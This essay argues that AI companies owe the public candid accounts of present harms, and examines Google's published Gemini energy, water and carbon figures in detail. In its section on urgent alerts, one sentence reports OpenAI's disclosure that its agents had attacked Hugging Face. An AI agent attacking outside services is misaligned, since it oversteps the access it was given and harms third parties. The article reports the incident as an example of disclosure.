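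Newport wants AI companies to justify their products' costs as ordinary product makers do, and to affirm that they do not intend to cause existential damage. He is concerned partly because he believes the warnings make tens of millions of people anxious. If he is right, the warnings are themselves a present-day harm, though his blog post gives no figures. One of his readers objected that fossil fuel companies in the 1970s knew their business posed grave risks and worked hard to conceal it. Another replied that AI companies do the opposite, and recommended that they follow Demis Hassabis, who in that reader's view acknowledges future risks without the drama.

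That promise would add little, because people fear that AI companies will cause a catastrophe by accident, and hardly anyone accuses them of planning one. If a chief executive privately puts the chance of disaster at 10% or more, as Dario Amodei does, a reassuring statement would mislead the public about his most important belief. A company can honestly say less about long-term risk only if its leaders think the risk is small.

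### Does a company owe the public this account?

The moral argument that a company has a duty to acknowledge harm has three premises. The company causes the harm or profits from it, knows things about it that other people cannot find out, and asks for the public's trust.

*Causing or profiting.* The premise is strongest where a company acts directly. xAI installed gas turbines to power a data center in Memphis. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes a University of Tennessee analysis which found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, then spiked in nearby neighbourhoods. The link is less direct for job losses, because an employer stands between the AI company and the person who loses work. Profit alone is too weak a link to create a duty. If it were enough, a company that sells office chairs to xAI would have to report on Grok's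 deepfakes. A better test is whether the company could foresee the harm and helped cause it. By that test, a developer that advertises its agents as a replacement for junior staff owes more of an explanation than one whose customers thought of the idea themselves.

In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated how much electricity he had used in eight weeks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. His computer had recorded all 3.2 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, but Anthropic publishes no figure for energy per token. He therefore used three outside methods, which gave estimates from about 70 to 330 kilowatt-hours. Anthropic could probably have resolved this uncertainty by publishing the figure.

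The knowledge premise fails for national employment, because a tax office knows more about it than any AI company does. A company's duty there is to share the part it can see, such as which tasks customers hand over to its agents. The premise must also cover what companies could find out with reasonable effort. Otherwise, they could escape the duty by never measuring anything.

Amodei accepts much of this reasoning when it is applied to catastrophic risks. He said in June that Anthropic had at first supported transparency laws because nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and disclosure would let scientists and the public see them better. People are just as unsure how often chatbots deepen delusions, and only the companies have records of the conversations.

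Companies ask for different degrees of trust. Anthropic asks readers to believe its warnings, its safety ratings and its judgement that society is better off because it exists. A company that warns about dangerous behaviour across its industry is less believable if it leaves out its own, so asking for trust creates a duty to give everyone a balanced account. The narrower duty to answer the people a company has hurt doesn't depend on asking for trust. xAI would owe its neighbours in Memphis the facts about its turbines even if it had never asked anyone to trust it.

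### The price of protecting candid reports

Lawyers will object that every admission helps plaintiffs. Companies can reduce this risk by publishing rates instead of discussing individual cases, as OpenAI did with users in crisis, though a published rate still shows that the company knew about the problem. But understating harms is also risky, because a company's own staff may contradict it. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) pointed out that Jacob Coxon's resignation came about three weeks before Anthropic's prospectus was due.

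Lawmakers could protect companies that report harms candidly. American pilots who report an unintentional mistake to a NASA database within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. US federal courts do not let plaintiffs use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, since owners might otherwise leave the hazard in place. A similar rule could stop plaintiffs from quoting a company's harm report as proof of fault, but still let them use its emails, logs and witnesses.

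An invented example shows what such a rule would cost. A product injures 100 people, who each lose $1 million.

| What the company does | People who win in court | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 10 | $10 million |
| Publishes a report that plaintiffs can quote | 50 | $50 million |
| Publishes a report that they can read but not quote | 20 | $20 million |

Without protection, publishing the report costs the company $40 million more than saying nothing. With protection, it costs $10 million more, and a better reputation or a modest fine for silence might make up the difference. Ten more people also win than if the company had said nothing, because they can use the report to work out where to look. But if the company would have published anyway, the people it injured lose $30 million under protection and get nothing in return.

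Protection therefore makes sense for reports that a government cannot compel, but very little sense for reports that the law already requires. Anthropic takes a compatible position in its June proposal, arguing that following federal rules should not by itself bring immunity, a safe harbor or a presumption against liability under state law. Any protection should cover only the wording of the report, because if it covered the underlying records, a company could keep its most damaging facts out of court by putting them in the report.

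### Urgency, doubt and show

Some people worry that a warning about engineered pandemics will lose its force if it appears alongside complaints about water use and copyright. That is a good reason to keep urgent alerts short. OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, for example, did not need a section on copyright. But readers of a risk report published every six months want a full picture, and its writers have time to provide one. Present harms can get lost in a long document just as easily as catastrophic risks, so the report should open with a short summary of both.

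A company may also say that it cannot admit a harm while experts dispute the cause, as they do over electricity prices. Ostrovsky cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study which found that growing demand for power was associated with lower average retail prices at state level. Virginia and other states with many data centers often had smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025. In early 2026, however, wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher than a year before, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase (19 percentage points) to data center construction. Some observers instead blame poor forecasts by the regional grid operator.

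A company with data centers in that region could publish all of this in a paragraph, followed by how much power its own sites use, without accepting blame for anyone's bill. Uncertainty about a cause is a reason to give a range and name the rival explanations, but it doesn't justify hiding what the company can measure.

Admissions made for show are harder to prevent. A company that picks its figures after seeing the results can nearly always find a flattering one, and its statement may still be entirely true. Published figures on AI's energy use show how this works.

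### Energy as a specimen

Google has published the best-documented energy figure of any large AI company. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported that the median text prompt to the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025, less than a television uses in nine seconds. AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this, supporting processors and memory 0.06, idle machines held in reserve 0.02, and cooling and other overheads 0.02. A narrower method that counted only the chips, in the most efficient data centers, gave 0.10 Wh. Google deserves credit for publishing the larger number. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured different hardware and found that chip-only figures miss 41% to 45% of a system's power, close to the 42% in Google's breakdown.

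The figure covers only text and leaves out the energy used to train the model, store data, carry the prompt over outside networks and run the user's device. Google's accompanying estimate of five drops of water counts cooling at the data center. Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, notes that researchers get a far higher figure by adding the water that power plants use.

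Google's estimate of 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide per prompt depends on an accounting choice. Elsworth and colleagues used an emissions rate of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, which gives Google credit for the clean energy it buys. Without that credit, the rate would be 345 grams, and the estimate would rise to about 0.09 grams per prompt. Both methods are standard, but a reader who sees only the lower result won't know that the other is nearly three times as high.

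Google does not seem to have published a newer energy figure. Its *Innovating across our operations and supply chain*, a web page with data for 2025, still uses the comparison with television and notes that nobody has independently verified the estimates. OpenAI gave its figure of 0.34 Wh without explaining how it was calculated.

Outsiders have produced more recent estimates. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, compared 134 published estimates. Five of them covered ordinary answers from large chatbots, and all five were between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh, so Google's figure is believable for what it covers. Ostrovsky puts a 100-word message to a free chatbot at about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

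If people sent Gemini a billion prompts a day, at a median of 0.24 Wh each, the prompts would use about 240 megawatt-hours a day, or about 10 megawatts continuously. The billion is only an illustration, and the result is a rough estimate because multiplying a median by the number of prompts does not give an exact total. The last row of the table uses the total for Google's data centers from S&P Global (2026).

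| Unit | Electricity | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 0.24 Wh | Nine seconds of television |
| A billion prompts in one day | 240 megawatt-hours | A day's use by about 8,300 American households |
| Continuous power | 10 megawatts | 1% of a large nuclear reactor's output |
| A year of those prompts | 0.088 terawatt-hours | 0.2% of what Google's data centers used in 2025 |
| All of Google's data centers in 2025 | 42 terawatt-hours | 38% more than in 2024 |

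The first row is useful to somebody who feels guilty about asking a chatbot for a recipe, but almost useless to a town deciding whether to allow a data center. The fourth row shows that even a billion ordinary text prompts a day would account for very little of Google's electricity use. The rest goes to search, video, cloud customers, training and other AI products, and none of these figures shows how much of that electricity AI uses.

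Joshi (2026), in *Google’s exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat*, accuses Google of "efficiency-washing", meaning that it advertises efficiency gains to play down the total. Google reported that the energy for a median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. According to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026), the company's electricity use rose 37% in 2025, its emissions 18% and its water consumption 34%. Google published these totals itself, but the highlights page for its *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) has six favourable figures, such as the amount of clean energy it contracted, and leaves out total electricity use and total emissions. Joshi's charge fits that page much better than the full report.

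The prompt is also becoming a poor unit for measuring AI's energy use. Hausfather typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, which triggered more than 14,000 calls to the model. He estimates that each prompt used about 150 Wh (range 60 to 290), roughly 600 times as much as a median chat prompt. He compares counting prompts to measuring driving by the number of trips. Bahi also gives 150 Wh for a task delegated to an agent, but takes that figure from Hausfather, so the estimate is still based on one unusually heavy user.

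A median can hide such use completely. Suppose that 99 prompts in every 100 use 0.24 Wh and one starts an agent that uses 150 Wh. The median is still 0.24 Wh, but the average is 1.74 Wh, and a billion prompts a day would need 72 megawatts instead of the 10 that the median implies. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026) suggests energy per successful task as a more meaningful measure for agents. A company could answer both the user and the town by publishing that figure and its total consumption.

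### What a reader can check

Six items are enough to test a statement about any present harm. The right-hand column applies them to what Google has published about energy and water.

| Item | What to look for | Google's energy and water figures |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | A rate and a total, in the same units every year | Yearly totals for the company; a prompt figure for May 2025 only |
| Who bears the harm | Particular groups or places, including people who are not customers | 87% of fresh water came from sources at low or medium risk of depletion; its web page does not locate the other 13% |
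| The company's part | The share due to its own products | Company totals, with no separate figure for AI among those above |
| Why the company tolerates it | The alternative it rejected, and what that would have cost | Joshi quotes it as writing that helpful AI "requires energy and resources" |
| Remedy | Who gets what, by when, and whether it worked | Contracts for 12 gigawatts of clean energy in 2025, though actual output may differ |
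| Outside verification | Who checked, and whether they could publish a bad result | None for the prompt figure |
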